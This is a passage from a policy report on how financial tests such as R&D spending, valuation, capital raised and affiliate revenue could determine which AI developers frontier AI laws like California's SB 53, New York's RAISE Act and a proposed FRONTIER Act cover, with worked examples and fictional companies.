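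A developer can use computing to generate training data, for example by having one model write millions of worked solutions and training the next model on them. The first model runs the same way it does when answering customers, so an accountant who sorted costs by type of computing might count this as serving users. The words "attributable to" in the bill suggest sorting by purpose instead, which would count it as training. Artificial data causes less trouble for a spending test than for a count of training operations, because the developer has to pay for the computing however a statute classifies it.

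Developers can also buy this kind of data from a rival's model. Mint reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, probably including other laboratories that trained models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months, that would be $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, though nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of it came from laboratories. A laboratory that buys data this way is spending on training, but it has good reason to conceal the purchase.

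Failed runs should count as development spending, because they use the same staff and chips as successful ones and can produce a dangerous model that the developer decides not to release. If Hasketh spends $150 million on a run that produces nothing useful and $90 million on a second run that works, it has spent $240 million on development, but a test of $100 million per model might count only the $90 million. Under international accounting rules, a company that had capitalised the failed run would have to write it off, and the loss might appear somewhere other than R&D. The bill's definition avoids this problem too.

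When an AI agent writes code for a new model, the computing it uses is a development cost. The agent's developer pays only the cost of running it, while another company that uses the same agent pays the full price, so the same work can add different amounts to their R&D spending.

A more serious problem is that agents could make research cheaper. Suppose 100 engineers cost $100 million a year and agents can do their work for $10 million of computing. A developer that replaced the engineers with agents would report $90 million less in spending for the same amount of research. Mint reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure of research, but even a tenth of that gain would make it hard to compare R&D spending in 2024 and 2026. So far the leading developers have responded by spending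 more, but a smaller developer might keep the savings and stay below the threshold.

### DeepSeek and other cheap followers

DeepSeek's V3 model is the best-known example of cheap training. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip use at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Almost all of those hours went to pretraining.

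DeepSeek stated that its widely quoted training cost excluded earlier research and the experiments it had used to choose the model's design and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek calculated it using a rental rate of $2 an hour for chips it already had. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times that figure.

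Neither number is DeepSeek's annual R&D spending. The lower one covers a single training run, while the higher one covers equipment bought over several years, some of which DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and some of which served users. SemiAnalysis also had to make its estimate without DeepSeek's accounts. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up between 9.6% and 22.6% of R&D computing at other companies. If the same range applied to DeepSeek, V3 would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million. That is probably too low for the whole company, which was also working on other models, but it shows how far the estimates differ.

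DeepSeek's claim shows that a developer can make a strong open-weight model with a final training run that costs a small fraction of $100 million. It doesn't prove that anyone with $6 million can build a similar model, or show whether DeepSeek has ever spent $1 billion on research in one year. Under the FRONTIER Act, that spending would matter only if DeepSeek also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro used about a tenth of that.

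Z.ai and MiniMax are better evidence that developers can follow the leaders cheaply, because their spending figures come from documents they filed for their listings. Z.ai spent $216 million a year on research computing, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent. Yet its later model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's short hacking tasks. Z.ai has probably increased its spending since the period its filing covers, but its spending on research computing would have had to grow more than fourfold to reach $1 billion a year, the threshold in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is easier to reach because it averages a third of that a year and counts spending on staff.

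Followers save money by learning what works from the leaders. Denain and Wu reason that followers should therefore need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of their research computing.

MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for training. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. Whether or not followers divide their budgets as predicted, MiniMax and Z.ai both had far smaller research budgets than OpenAI.

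A lower threshold of $100 million a year would cover both Z.ai and MiniMax on these figures, before adjusting for differences in wages and prices between countries. It would also cover many startups with no model near the frontier. A spending threshold can't separate these groups, because an unsuccessful startup may spend as much as a successful follower. A law could use the lower threshold to decide whose models the regulator tests, and impose further duties only on developers whose models do well on the tests.

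### Companies with other kinds of AI

A test based on R&D spending can also include companies that matter little for the dangers of general-purpose models. A carmaker may spend billions on self-driving software, a drug company on models that predict how molecules bind, and an advertising company on programs that predict what people will click. These systems have their own risks, but a framework for preventing help with biological weapons would be of little use for lane-keeping software.

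The sample statute by Ball and Ramakrishnan would exclude such companies because it counts only work on broadly trained models with a stated or foreseeable general purpose. The carmaker has an enormous dataset, but nearly all of it shows roads, and the company's software has one purpose. The drug company's molecular models are just as narrow. Most of the advertising company's spending would also be excluded, although its spending on a chatbot would count.

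The word "foreseeable" means a developer can't avoid being counted by claiming a narrow purpose for a model that can obviously do much more. Some cases remain difficult. If the carmaker trains a model on text and video from across the internet to help its cars understand unusual situations, the model may also be able to write programs. If the drug company builds an AI scientist that reads papers, plans experiments and writes code, the model is effectively general-purpose. Both projects should count, because the models' abilities could be dangerous whatever the company sells.

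The FRONTIER Act handles narrow AI less well. It counts spending on any kind of artificial intelligence, so it relies on its compute threshold to exclude carmakers and drug companies. That works until one of them trains a large general-purpose model. Suppose a carmaker has spent $1.5 billion on driving software over three years and $80 million on one general-purpose model, trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations. Its car sales easily meet the revenue test, so it would be a large frontier developer under the bill. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, only the $80 million would count, and the carmaker would have no obligations.

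Legislators could exclude the carmaker's driving software from the spending test by counting only work on foundation models, a term already in the bill. The US House of Representatives defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. This limit would hardly change the spending counted for OpenAI and Anthropic. It would still be difficult to separate foundation model work from other work inside one company, where the same engineers and chips may contribute to both.

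### Who decides what counts

Companies classify their own spending, and the large technology companies rarely publish the figures needed to apply a spending threshold. Alphabet, Google's parent, reports R&D for the whole group, including work on search, phones and cloud computing. It puts the cost of developing its general AI models in a category with other shared costs, such as legal and finance departments. Outside estimates of the AI part have wide ranges. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was using computing equal to between 1.0 million and 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. The uncertainty is largely because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and its other AI products.

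AI research spending is easier to measure at independent laboratories because AI is nearly all they do, but research costs still have to be separated from the cost of serving customers. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Its research figure for the first half of 2026 is therefore an estimate, even though it has published accounts.

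The method of dividing computing costs between research and customer use can decide whether a law covers a company. Suppose a developer pays $1.4 billion a year for computing and $400 million for research staff. Its chips serve customers 45% of the time, run research 40% of the time, and are idle the other 15%.

| Treatment of idle time | Computing counted as R&D ($ million) | Total R&D with staff ($ million) |
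|---|---:|---:|
| All charged to customers | 560 | 960 |
| Divided in proportion to use | 659 | 1,059 |
| All charged to research | 770 | 1,170 |

All three methods are defensible. Denain and Wu note that research leaves chips idle more often than final training runs do, because jobs fail and researchers need time between experiments. This supports charging more of the idle time to research, but a company that wanted to stay below $1 billion would prefer the first method. A regulator could prescribe one method and require developers to keep records of how they use their chips. Large developers presumably track this already, since they have to decide every day which work to run on them.

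Private companies usually don't publish their spending, and what the public knows about OpenAI's 2025 spending comes from a leak. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) and Asianet Newsable both repeat the Financial Times's figures, so their agreement is not extra evidence that the figures are right.

These gaps matter little for the biggest developers, which spend far more than any proposed threshold. Private companies that spend several hundred million dollars a year are the hardest to classify. They may be followers with capable models, and they do not have to disclose their spending publicly. A law could require every developer that has trained a model above a modest compute threshold to send the regulator a one-page statement of its development spending, prepared by a prescribed method and signed by an auditor.

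## Valuation and capital raised

Private AI laboratories seldom publish their research spending, but they often announce how much money they have raised and at what valuation. A threshold based on either figure can cover a laboratory with no revenue, because investors can fund and value a company before it has customers.

### How a funding round sets a valuation

A private company has no daily share price, so analysts multiply the price of the shares sold in its latest funding round by the total number of shares, including those set aside for staff. The result is the post-money valuation, which includes the cash investors have just put in. Subtracting that cash gives the pre-money valuation. Some of these figures come from press releases and others are estimates from regulatory filings, according to *What Makes a Peer?* (2026), a paper on comparing private companies. In February 2026, for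 example, SoftBank agreed to invest in OpenAI at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Adding a later round of $122 billion gives the widely quoted total of $852 billion, as *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) explains.

This method values every share at the price of the newest ones. But new investors often get special rights, and the price they pay includes the value of those rights. In year 2, investors paid Tarnfield, the invented company from earlier sections, $2 billion for a tenth of its shares, which gave it a valuation of $20 billion. Suppose their contract entitles them to get their $2 billion back before other shareholders receive anything if someone buys the company, and that a buyer is equally likely to pay $20 billion or $8 billion. The new investors receive $2 billion either way, as their tenth of $20 billion or as a refund if the price is $8 billion,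 so they have paid a fair price (ignoring interest). But the whole company is worth only $14 billion on average, so the reported valuation is 43% too high.

Real valuations have a similar bias. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2017, last revised 2019), Gornall and Strebulaev studied 135 American unicorns, which are private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each share class from legal filings and valued the classes separately with a financial model. Reported valuations were 48% above fair value on average, and 14 companies were overvalued by more than 100%. Almost half (65 companies) would not have been unicorns at fair value. Of the companies studied, 30% had promised their newest investors payment ahead of everyone else, and 15% had guaranteed them a minimum return if the company listed on a stock market.

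The study predates today's AI laboratories, whose contracts with investors may be more or less generous. If OpenAI's valuation were also 48% too high, the company would still be worth about $576 billion, far above any threshold meant to find frontier developers. The bias matters more for smaller companies. A reported valuation of $12 billion would shrink to about $8 billion, which could decide whether a $10 billion threshold covers the company. Legislators could define valuation as the newest share price times all shares and accept that it will usually be too high. That would cover a few companies needlessly, which is usually less harmful than missing companies that should be covered.

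### Laboratories with many investors and few customers

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 and raised $1 billion within four months, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* In early 2025 SSI had about 20 employees and was raising another $2 billion at a $30 billion valuation, six times its valuation the previous September. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that SSI will not release any product until it has built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. The company gave no public demonstrations in its first two years, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA, que não tem produto* (2026). In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could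 be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that a first model might be close.

Thinking Machines Lab has been more open about its work. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025. Its first product, released that October, was Tinker, a tool for fine-tuning models that other companies have published, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company released Inkling, an open-weight model that it admits is not the best available. A stronger model, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November. The company first offered it only through Tinker and planned to publish the parameters after outside safety tests, according to ANI's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*.

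The table shows reported valuations and money raised in billions of dollars.

| Date | Laboratory | Valuation | Total raised | Released so far |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| September 2024 | SSI | 5 | 1 | Nothing |
| Early 2025 | SSI | 30 | 3 | Nothing |
| July 2025 | Thinking Machines | 12 | 2 | Nothing |
| July 2026 | SSI | about 32 | 7 or 8, including a new investment from Nvidia | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Thinking Machines | 40, before new money | 2, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia and about 5 in a round close to completion | Tinker and two models |

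A valuation threshold of $10 billion would have covered SSI by early 2025, while American laws with a revenue test would have imposed at most their basic duties on it. The threshold would also have covered Thinking Machines in July 2025, three months before its first product and a year before its first model. A regulator could have used that year to learn what the company planned to train and how it would protect its models' parameters.

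Many other new laboratories are in a similar position. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 research laboratories founded over two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial, so at least 19 had nothing on sale. Most raised much less than SSI. If the count includes both SSI, which raised $8 billion, and Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion, the other 27 raised an average of about $480 million each.

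### What investors are paying for

A valuation reflects the profit that investors expect, which may have little to do with what a company's models can do today. An investor who sees a 3% chance that SSI will be worth $1 trillion, and otherwise expects it to be worth nothing, would value it at $30 billion. Another company could have the same valuation because it sells an ordinary product to reliable customers. JNS reports that SSI's investors were paying mainly for Sutskever.

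Investors sometimes know things that a regulator doesn't. According to Exame, Nvidia agreed to invest in SSI only after getting rare access to the laboratory's secret research. That is some evidence that SSI has made progress, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest, because SSI will use its chips. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reports that SSI expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. That increase should concern a safety regulator more than the share price.

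High valuations are also common among AI companies that train no frontier model. TypeSafe AI raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion in October 2026, less than a month after it released its model, Jev. The model produces probabilities that other software uses to make automatic decisions and cannot write text or programs, according to Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026). A threshold low enough to cover SSI in September 2024, when investors valued it at $5 billion, would also cover TypeSafe. TypeSafe claims that a third of the 500 largest American companies use Jev. If so, a fault in the model could be costly, but frontier AI laws do not address that kind of harm.

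Valuations can change too quickly or too slowly. Some investors' estimates of Anthropic's worth changed too quickly in autumn 2026. Anthropic went public on 19 November, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*, so its valuation now changes every trading day. A private company's valuation usually stays the same until its next funding round. In July 2026 the press still put SSI at about $32 billion, close to its early 2025 valuation, regardless of what the laboratory had achieved in the meantime.

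Some developers have no valuation of their own. Investors cannot buy shares in Google DeepMind alone, and Alphabet's share price reflects the whole group. State laboratories and universities have no shares to sell. A law based only on valuation would miss a frontier model from any of these developers unless it used the value of a parent company.

### The Digital Markets Act as a precedent

The European Union has already used market value to decide which technology companies get special duties. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules to keep digital markets fair and open to competitors. The rules bind gatekeepers, the large online platforms that other businesses need to reach their customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests:

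- **Size.** It had turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU in each of the past three financial years, OR an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. A company without listed shares uses an equivalent fair value.
- **Users.** Its platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, along with a minimum number of business users.
- **Duration.** It has met the user test for three years.

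The European Commission designated ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, as a gatekeeper in September 2023. ByteDance asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It accepted that it met the thresholds but argued that its global value came mainly from its business in China, and that its low turnover in the EU showed it had no significant impact there. *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that the General Court rejected this argument in July 2024. The court held that the Commission could treat ByteDance's global value, together with TikTok's many European users, as a sign of its financial capacity and its potential to earn money from those users.

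The court's reasoning about financial capacity suits a safety law. A developer can train a dangerous model with money from any country, so there is little reason to count only the value it earns locally. But the court relied on value and users together, and a laboratory like SSI has no users. Neither laboratory's valuation would reach €75 billion (about $82 billion at the exchange rate in Silicon UK's *TikTok Parent Loses Bid To Avoid EU ‘Gatekeeper’ Label*). A safety law modelled on the DMA would therefore need a lower value threshold and a different second test, such as training compute or spending on general-purpose AI.

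The DMA also lets a company challenge the presumption by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that "manifestly call into question" whether it is a gatekeeper. In October 2026 Andrea Biondi, an adviser to the EU's highest court, interpreted this to mean that the arguments must be compelling and have no obvious weaknesses. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that the Commission must open an investigation before it can reject arguments that meet this standard.

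Biondi recommended that the court dismiss ByteDance's appeal, though the judges had asked him about only part of it. Judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases, and as of October their ruling was still months away, according to Reuters' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. At a hearing in May, ByteDance's lawyers had complained that the presumption covers both fast-growing challengers and established giants. The Commission replied that the law is meant to allow action before a platform becomes untouchable, Courthouse News reported.

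A right to challenge the presumption would correct some errors of a valuation threshold. TypeSafe could show a regulator that its model produces no text or code, and the regulator could release it from the duties. SSI would have to explain what it was training, which a regulator would want to know. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the evidence. It could also lead to long disputes. ByteDance, for example, was still waiting for a final ruling three years after its designation. In the EU, a court case does not by itself suspend a company's duties, and a safety law would need the same rule.

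### Money raised

Capital raised is the total investors have paid into a company. It excludes what they pay employees or earlier investors for existing shares, because that money goes to the sellers. Unlike a valuation, it does not depend on what the remaining shares might be worth, and a regulator can check it against bank records.

Capital raised also limits what a laboratory can spend. A company's total spending to date cannot exceed what it has raised, earned in revenue and borrowed, so a laboratory with no revenue or debt can spend only what it has raised. SSI had raised about $3 billion before Nvidia's investment in July 2026, so it could not have spent more than that in its first two years without borrowing. That is less than a sixth of what OpenAI reportedly spent on R&D in 2025 alone. SSI's budget could not be inferred from its $32 billion valuation.

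Money raised can also identify a developer earlier than R&D spending, because a laboratory needs the cash before it can pay for large experiments. By early 2025, SSI had raised three times the $1 billion that a company must spend to count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, though SSI may not have spent any of the money.

Press reports of money raised are less reliable than bank records. In September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* put the laboratory's planned round at $1 billion or more. Soon after, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that the round would be $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half from Nvidia. The round had still not closed in November, when *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a Russian article relaying a Business Insider report,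 put it at $5 billion. The reported valuation stayed at about $40 billion. Estimates of how much SSI has raised in total also differ by $1 billion, partly because Nvidia did not say how much it had invested.

The spending limit is less strict if suppliers provide computing on credit or in exchange for shares. In March 2026 Thinking Machines announced that it would start installing at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems in 2027. According to The Daily Upside, Nvidia's chief executive had put the cost of that much capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, at least 25 times the $2 billion that Thinking Machines had raised in 2025. The laboratory could spread the cost by renting the data centre from another company, but even $50 billion over five years is $10 billion a year, twice what it was negotiating to raise in November. The plan therefore depends on more investment, large revenue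 or generous terms from suppliers. A regulator that looked only at money raised could underestimate how much computing the laboratory was about to get.

A law could require any company that trains general-purpose models and has raised more than $1 billion in the past three years to tell the regulator what it is training and how much computing power it has arranged to use. The regulator could then base heavier duties on the answers. TypeSafe would be exempt because its model is not general-purpose, and a small startup would be exempt because it has raised too little. The rule would still miss a laboratory that a rich parent company funds from its profits, because it may never need outside investors.

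## Company groups, public bodies and non-profits

If a laboratory is funded by its parent company's profits, whether a financial test covers it depends on whose money the law counts along with the laboratory's own.

### Affiliates and control

California's SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own. A company is an affiliate if it is linked to the developer by control, "directly or indirectly", according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. Neither law defines control. In company law, control usually means the power to direct a company's management, and the surest ways to have it are to hold more than half the votes or choose most of the directors.

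Pellworth, a fictional developer, has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Dunmere, a transport company, owns 70% of Pellworth, and Castlow, a cloud company, owns the other 30%. The table gives last year's revenue in millions of dollars.

| Company | Place in the group | Affiliate? | Revenue in its own accounts | Revenue from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pellworth | The developer | – | 120 | 0 |
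| Pellworth Sales | Pellworth owns 100% | Yes, Pellworth controls it | 200 | 200 |
| Dunmere | Owns 70% of Pellworth | Yes, it controls Pellworth | 150 | 150 |
| Dunmere Freight | Dunmere owns 100% | Yes, under common control | 100 | 100 |
| Castlow | Owns 30% of Pellworth | Probably not | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Total without Castlow | | | 570 | 450 |

Pellworth's $120 million comes entirely from its sales subsidiary, which pays for the right to sell the model. Adding up the companies' separate accounts counts that money twice and puts the group above California's $500 million threshold. Consolidated accounts, which a parent prepares for its whole group, leave out internal payments and put the group below the threshold. Neither state law specifies which method to use. Consolidated revenue is the better choice, because otherwise a group could change its legal status by changing how its companies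 bill one another.

An affiliate's revenue counts in full, so the total includes all of Dunmere's $150 million even though Dunmere owns only 70% of Pellworth. Castlow's revenue is excluded as long as Castlow doesn't control Pellworth. If Castlow's contract let it appoint four of Pellworth's seven directors, it would probably have control with only 30% of the shares, and the total would then exceed $40 billion.

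American banking law is more precise. It treats an investor as controlling a bank if it has 25% of any class of voting shares, can elect most of the directors, or otherwise has a controlling influence. Castlow would count under the first test if its shares carry votes. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, but it would include some investors with no say over research. The power to choose directors seems a better test for a safety law, because directors can stop a training run or a release.

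The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, defines affiliates much as California does, but only where the control runs "through an intermediary". Read literally, this covers a parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it directly. The bill counts affiliates' revenue and AI spending along with the developer's own, so the definition affects both tests. A court would probably not accept such an odd result, but copying California's "directly or indirectly" would remove the doubt.

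### Research in one subsidiary, sales in another

DeepMind Technologies Limited is the British company from which Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, grew. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 records turnover of £1,325 million (about $1.7 billion). Other Alphabet companies paid all of it for research and development. They also employ the people who do the work, and Google LLC has promised to support the company financially for at least a year.

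These accounts are a poor guide to the laboratory's size. Turnover fell by 13% from £1,527 million in 2023, the year Google combined DeepMind's teams with Google Brain, its other AI research group. Much of the fall may reflect how Alphabet divides its costs rather than a reduction in research, because administrative expenses fell too, which DeepMind attributes to lower charges from other companies in the group.

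Customers pay other companies in the group. Google Ireland, which sells advertising across much of Europe, had turnover of €95.1 billion in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026). Payments to other group companies helped push its administrative costs to €72.9 billion. Of its 5,331 staff, 3,363 worked in sales and marketing. Under a law that assessed each company separately, the enormous sales would belong to a company that mostly sells advertisements, while the company that does the research would have no outside customers.

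A revenue test that counts affiliates easily covers Alphabet. The group had revenue of $127.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. At that rate, it takes in $500 million in less than nine hours.

OpenAI has a similar but smaller arrangement in London. *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026), in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary had revenue of £293 million in 2025, up from £79.2 million the year before. This money came from the American parent, not from British ChatGPT subscribers. The parent reimburses the subsidiary for research and other services and adds a margin, so the subsidiary made a pre-tax profit of £31.7 million while the group as a whole lost billions.

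Such payments can also distort a spending test. The subsidiary reported £117.8 million of R&D spending. If the parent recorded its payment for the same work as R&D, a regulator who added the two companies' figures would count the research twice. The FRONTIER Act covers amounts "paid or incurred" by the developer and its affiliates and has no rule for payments between them. The error would be trivial for OpenAI, but a group that spent $550 million over three years through a research subsidiary could appear to have spent $1.1 billion and so meet the bill's $1 billion threshold.

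### Mergers and sales

A merger can change a developer's revenue without changing its models. In March 2025 Elon Musk combined xAI, which makes the Grok models, with X, the social network formerly called Twitter. xAI had released Grok 3 a month earlier and had sold little, whereas X earned well over $500 million a year, mainly from advertising. If a law like California's had been in force and had counted only the developer's own revenue, the merger would probably have pushed xAI over the threshold, even though it made Grok 3 no more dangerous. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, adding revenue from rocket launches and satellite internet to the group's total.

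With affiliates included, neither merger would have made much difference. Musk had bought Twitter in 2022, before he founded xAI, and he also controlled SpaceX. New York's definition of a person includes individuals, so the three companies were probably under common control from the start. This result is more sensible because a developer's duties then depend on who controls it, not on when its owner merges his companies.

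It also means that xAI would have counted as large because its founder owned a social network and a rocket company, while a laboratory with an equally strong model whose founder owned nothing else would not have. This difference is reasonable only if the threshold is meant to identify developers that can afford the heavier duties, since a rich owner can pay for them.

The date on which a regulator checks for affiliates matters too. California and New York use revenue from the preceding calendar year, but the laws don't specify whether to count last year's affiliates or today's. Suppose a company with revenue of $10 billion buys a small laboratory that has trained a covered model on 1 July. If today's affiliates count, the laboratory becomes a large developer that day. If only last year's affiliates count, it becomes one in January. The first reading fits the wording better, but it could also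 let a group free its laboratory from the heavier duties at once by selling it to a few private investors. Legislators could prevent this by keeping those duties in place for a year or two after a sale.

### Large investors without control

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new company and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, received about 26%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, so it has control despite its smaller stake. Microsoft's annual revenue of more than $280 billion therefore doesn't count towards OpenAI's.

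Microsoft might have counted as controlling OpenAI under the 25% test from banking law, depending on the votes attached to its shares. A few months later it might have fallen below the threshold, even if its influence over OpenAI had not changed. The funding round that took OpenAI's valuation from $730 billion to $852 billion would have reduced a 27% stake to about 23% if Microsoft had bought no new shares.

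None of this affects OpenAI's status today, because its own revenue of $13 billion in 2025 is far above any threshold in force. It would have mattered in 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that August with little revenue, three years after Microsoft first invested $1 billion in it. A revenue test that included Microsoft could have covered OpenAI about 16 months earlier than one based on OpenAI's sales, but a control test gives up that earlier coverage.

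Counting every investor would be worse, though. Alphabet has invested in Anthropic and owns part of SpaceX. International Business Times UK reports that an unrealised loss on the SpaceX stake contributed to Alphabet's $8.7 billion loss on equity investments in the third quarter of 2026. If minority stakes made companies affiliates, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI would all belong to one group even though they compete, and so would every startup in which Alphabet holds a few per cent. Research spending is a better way to find a young laboratory with a rich backer, because it shows how much of the backer's money the laboratory is using.

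### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Liang Wenfeng co-founded the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer and in 2023 used its money to start DeepSeek. According to press accounts based on Chinese company records, he controls both. If that is right, the two companies are under common control, so High-Flyer's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's under the wording of the California and New York laws. DeepSeek's models have probably used too little training compute for either law to apply so far, but the question of common control would matter if it trained a larger model.

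A hedge fund's revenue is a poor basis for judging an AI laboratory with the same owner, because it depends on how the fund's investments perform. The money a fund manages belongs to its clients, and its own revenue consists of fees. A fund that manages $10 billion and charges 1% a year plus a fifth of any gains earns $100 million in a year without gains. If its investments rise by 25%, it also earns a fifth of the $2.5 billion gain, for a total of $600 million. The laboratory would become a large developer because the stock market had done well, and might stop being one the next year.

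Common control abroad is also hard to establish, even when the press has reported it. A founder may hold shares through several partnerships, and an American state can't easily order a Chinese hedge fund to hand over its books. New York requires large, privately held developers to name everyone who owns 5% or more of them or did so in the past five years. That list would help, but only developers that are already large have to file it. A developer whose status depends on its owner's other companies therefore has to decide for itself that it is large before the state sees the list.

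### Splitting a developer to stay below the line

A developer might also divide its research among several companies so that none of them reaches a spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer this objection with four tools that American law already has:

- Courts can "pierce the veil" of a sham company and hold its owners responsible for what it owes.
- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
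- The integrated-enterprise test in labour law treats several firms as one employer if they share owners, managers, operations and control over staff.
- Banking regulators group companies that are under common control.

They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt at evasion would be particularly obvious.

This answer is mostly convincing for American developers, though some of the four tools fit better than others. Veil piercing mainly settles who has to pay a debt, and courts use it reluctantly. The common-control test is much closer to what a safety law needs. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute refers only to "an individual or entity", so a regulator would have to persuade a court to treat the companies as one entity. Writing affiliates into the statute, as the FRONTIER Act does, settles most cases without a lawsuit.

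A developer with a research budget of $1.8 billion a year might move its data work and its experiments into two new companies, leaving each of the three with $600 million. If the same people control all three, an affiliates clause adds the budgets together again. If the developer sells the new companies to friendly investors and buys their results, its payments count as development spending, which brings its own total back to about $1.8 billion. The split reduces the developer's counted spending only if the new companies have their own money and pass on their results for free. Few investors would agree to that without a hidden promise of something in return. New York's law covers even this arrangement, because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert."

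Staying below the line is especially attractive in New York. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from a large frontier developer. This part of the law sets no penalty for smaller developers that neglect their basic duties. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so nobody knows yet how the state will treat smaller developers in practice.

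Ball and Ramakrishnan's reply is much weaker for a developer outside the regulator's reach. Even if it is obvious that three foreign companies are really one, a regulator needs documents to prove it and some means of enforcement. Fines work against a company with customers, staff or bank accounts in the country. A developer that publishes open-weight models from abroad may have none of these, and people can keep using its models whatever a court decides. A law could presume that companies with the same founder, researchers or chips are affiliates unless they show otherwise. The regulator would then not have to search for foreign records, but the law still wouldn't make a company with no presence in the country pay a fine.

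### Developers without commercial revenue

State institutes, charities and universities also train general-purpose models. The Technology Innovation Institute, which Abu Dhabi's government founded in 2020, makes the Falcon models. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, publishes the Olmo models and their training data. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in 2025.

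Training such a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The table applies this formula to the parameter and token counts that the developers have published.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | TII | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 4% |
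| Apertus 70B (2025) | Swiss public consortium | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6% |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1% |

None of the three models is near the threshold in American laws or was among the most capable of its time. No university or independent charity is known to train near the frontier today. State institutes are harder to judge from outside, because a government can secretly pay for a large training run. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit closest to the frontier, through its control of OpenAI.

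Revenue is a confusing measure for these organisations. American charities include gifts and grants in the total revenue on their annual tax returns. A non-profit laboratory that received a $600 million donation might therefore exceed a $500 million threshold, while a company that raised the same sum from investors would report no revenue from it. SB 53 doesn't define gross revenue. A court could well decide that the term covers only sales, but the laboratory and the company could still pay for the same training run.

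If a government counts as a person that controls a laboratory, every other company it owns is under common control with that laboratory, which would make TII an affiliate of Abu Dhabi's national oil company. New York seems to avoid this because its definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which appears to exclude governments. The same words may also exempt a state laboratory from the law altogether. California's definitions don't say what a person is.

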